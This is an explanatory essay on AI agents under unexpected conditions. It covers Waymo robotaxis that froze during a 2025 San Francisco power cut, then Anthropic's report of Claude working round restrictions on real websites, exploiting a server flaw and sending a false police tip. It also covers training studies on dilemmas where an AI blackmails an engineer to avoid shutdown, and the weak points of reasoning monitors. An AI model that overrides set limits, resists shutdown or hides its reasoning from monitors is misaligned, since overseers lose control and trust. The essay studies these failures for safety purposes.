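
On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, froze in the middle of rides across the city. Videos on social media showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

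Three days later, Waymo published its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first sends the company a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies, which in some cases added to the congestion. When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

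Both accounts are consistent with cars having stopped to wait for answers, but neither establishes how many did. Waymo gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stranded cars. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers faced the same junctions, but the company has an interest in saying so.

The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence for either kind of caution. Some of them may have followed a confirmation, so they don't show how well the cars would have managed with the four-way-stop rule alone.

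Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights and says that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. This outage differed in how many lights were dark at once, which shows that a designer can anticipate a change and still be unprepared for its scale.

Stopping is normally a low-risk way for a driverless car to handle uncertainty. One stopped taxi delays a few people, but dozens stopped on crowded streets during an emergency can obstruct ambulances and fire engines. The risk of stopping therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped, which a separate calculation for each car leaves out.

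### When every car asks at once

Asking for help works well when surprises are rare and independent. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and five helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. If each car drives for about 1,000 minutes between requests on an ordinary day, the helpers get about one request a minute, and fewer than one in 200 requests has to wait.

If a power cut makes each car ask for help after about 50 minutes of driving, the fleet initially sends 20 requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only five. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only five requests a minute. At that point, 250 cars are moving and 750 are waiting, for an average of two and a half hours.

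With $N$ cars, $c$ helpers, $s$ minutes per answer and $T$ minutes of driving between requests, the share of the fleet that keeps moving is roughly

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{c\,T}{N\,s}\right).$$

Doubling the number of helpers would keep half the cars moving. A fleet of 100 cars with the same five helpers would have had no serious backlog, so a procedure that works for a small fleet can fail as the fleet grows. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and is now adapting them to its current scale.

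The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the cars don't get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at the university, pointed out that some robotaxis in the images from that Saturday were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. For example, if three cars are stuck in a line and a helper answers the one at the back first, none of them moves.

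Better detection of unfamiliar situations would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Cars that run the same software tend to have low confidence in the same situations, so a more sensitive detector would trigger more requests when a shift affects the whole fleet.

The experiments on when to ask an expert gave each request a fixed penalty or limited how often the agent could ask, and the theoretical guarantees assume a mentor who answers. In a shared emergency, the downside of asking depends on how many others are asking. In the boot example, the help action is worth 0.25 because help always comes. If only one request in ten got an answer in time and the rest earned nothing, asking would be worth 0.025. An agent that accounted for this and judged each action by the minimum of its three reward models would answer "7", whose minimum is 0.05, instead of asking.

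That choice follows from the numbers, but the agent has no more information about boots than before. It needs another low-risk option that doesn't depend on a reply. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agents, for example, chose low digits after a signal that help was unavailable. A car, similarly, might find a place to park before asking for help. Waymo's cars did eventually park, but in response to an instruction to the fleet.

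After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was rolling out the update across its fleet. The update should increase $T$ during a power cut by making the cars less cautious in a condition that Waymo now understands, which seems reasonable after thousands of crossings. It would not help if smoke or flooded streets made every car unsure at once. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders, which could help with a wider range of events.

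### Agents that did not stop

Waymo's cars stopped and waited too much. Language-model agents have recently had the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's language model, acted on real websites and systems in unintended ways. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

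Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms.

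An ensemble would have added little in many of these cases, because a demand for a token or a fee is already a clear signal. The difficulty is interpreting it. Users want an agent to try again when a program fails to run or a page fails to load, so a cautious agent has to distinguish an obstacle it may get around from a limit someone set on purpose.

It is unknown whether pessimism would have stopped Claude. An ensemble could have helped only if at least one of its reward models gave a low score for evading a limit, and a quantilizer could have helped only if workarounds were already very rare in its base distribution.

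The deployment-time limits on Claude's web tool were not a form of pessimism, because they blocked some actions without lowering the value of others that achieved the same result. An agent intent on finishing its task therefore still had a reason to look for a way around them.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. The company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on several defences, including alignment training (training to make a model behave as its developers intend) and classifiers that look for misuse or misbehaviour.

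### Whether trained caution carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the effects of alignment training extend beyond the training examples. It used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude 4 models sometimes took the unethical option when given an ethical dilemma. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without tools that let the models act. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chatting, but not for agents. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the training left gaps, the models relied on what they had learned from general text. On this account, they treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

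Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
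| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows have the same result on this test, but the advice examples used about one twenty-eighth as much text. In separate automated audits, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour. A developer who looked only at the original test would have missed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it elsewhere.

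To produce the advice examples, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the change of setting only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 19%, so the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a great deal. This fits the results in the second and third rows, where the AI behaved well in all the examples but explained itself better in one set.

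In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises made models improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the exercises never required the tools.

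This method teaches the model a character and the reasons behind good behaviour, in the hope that it will apply them in situations that nobody listed. Unlike adversarial training, it uses no opponent or uncertainty set. If the method works, it avoids the main limitation of robust training. But it has no worst-case guarantee, and a low average rate of misbehaviour on three kinds of dilemma may hide a situation in which the model nearly always misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues list adversarial testing as remaining work, and don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if training encourages it.

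Many of the advice examples concern a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude faced a similar choice in the incidents on real websites, when a restriction kept it from finishing a task. Nobody has published a test of whether the advice training makes a model less likely to persist despite such a restriction.

One incident is weak evidence about the effects of narrower training. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Haiku 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike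 its training. A single false tip doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 had the same weakness, and Anthropic's other models may have done similar things.

Narrow training sometimes carries over to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Each agent improved its method by checking it against several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the targeted problem on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But these tests covered failures that the researchers had already identified and could measure, so they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to measure, which is where an unanticipated shift would cause trouble.

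Anthropic's overall experience with alignment training is less encouraging than its best experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they found their best training sets after trying many that had less effect. But a developer can't assume that character training has worked broadly just because it worked in the cases tested.

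Developers can watch for failures after deployment, such as by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey warns that this check may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. An agent that evades a restriction without writing about it would pass this check. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. As with the coin in CoinRun, these monitors can detect only what the network represents. A model that treats a restriction as just another obstacle may show no internal sign of wrongdoing.
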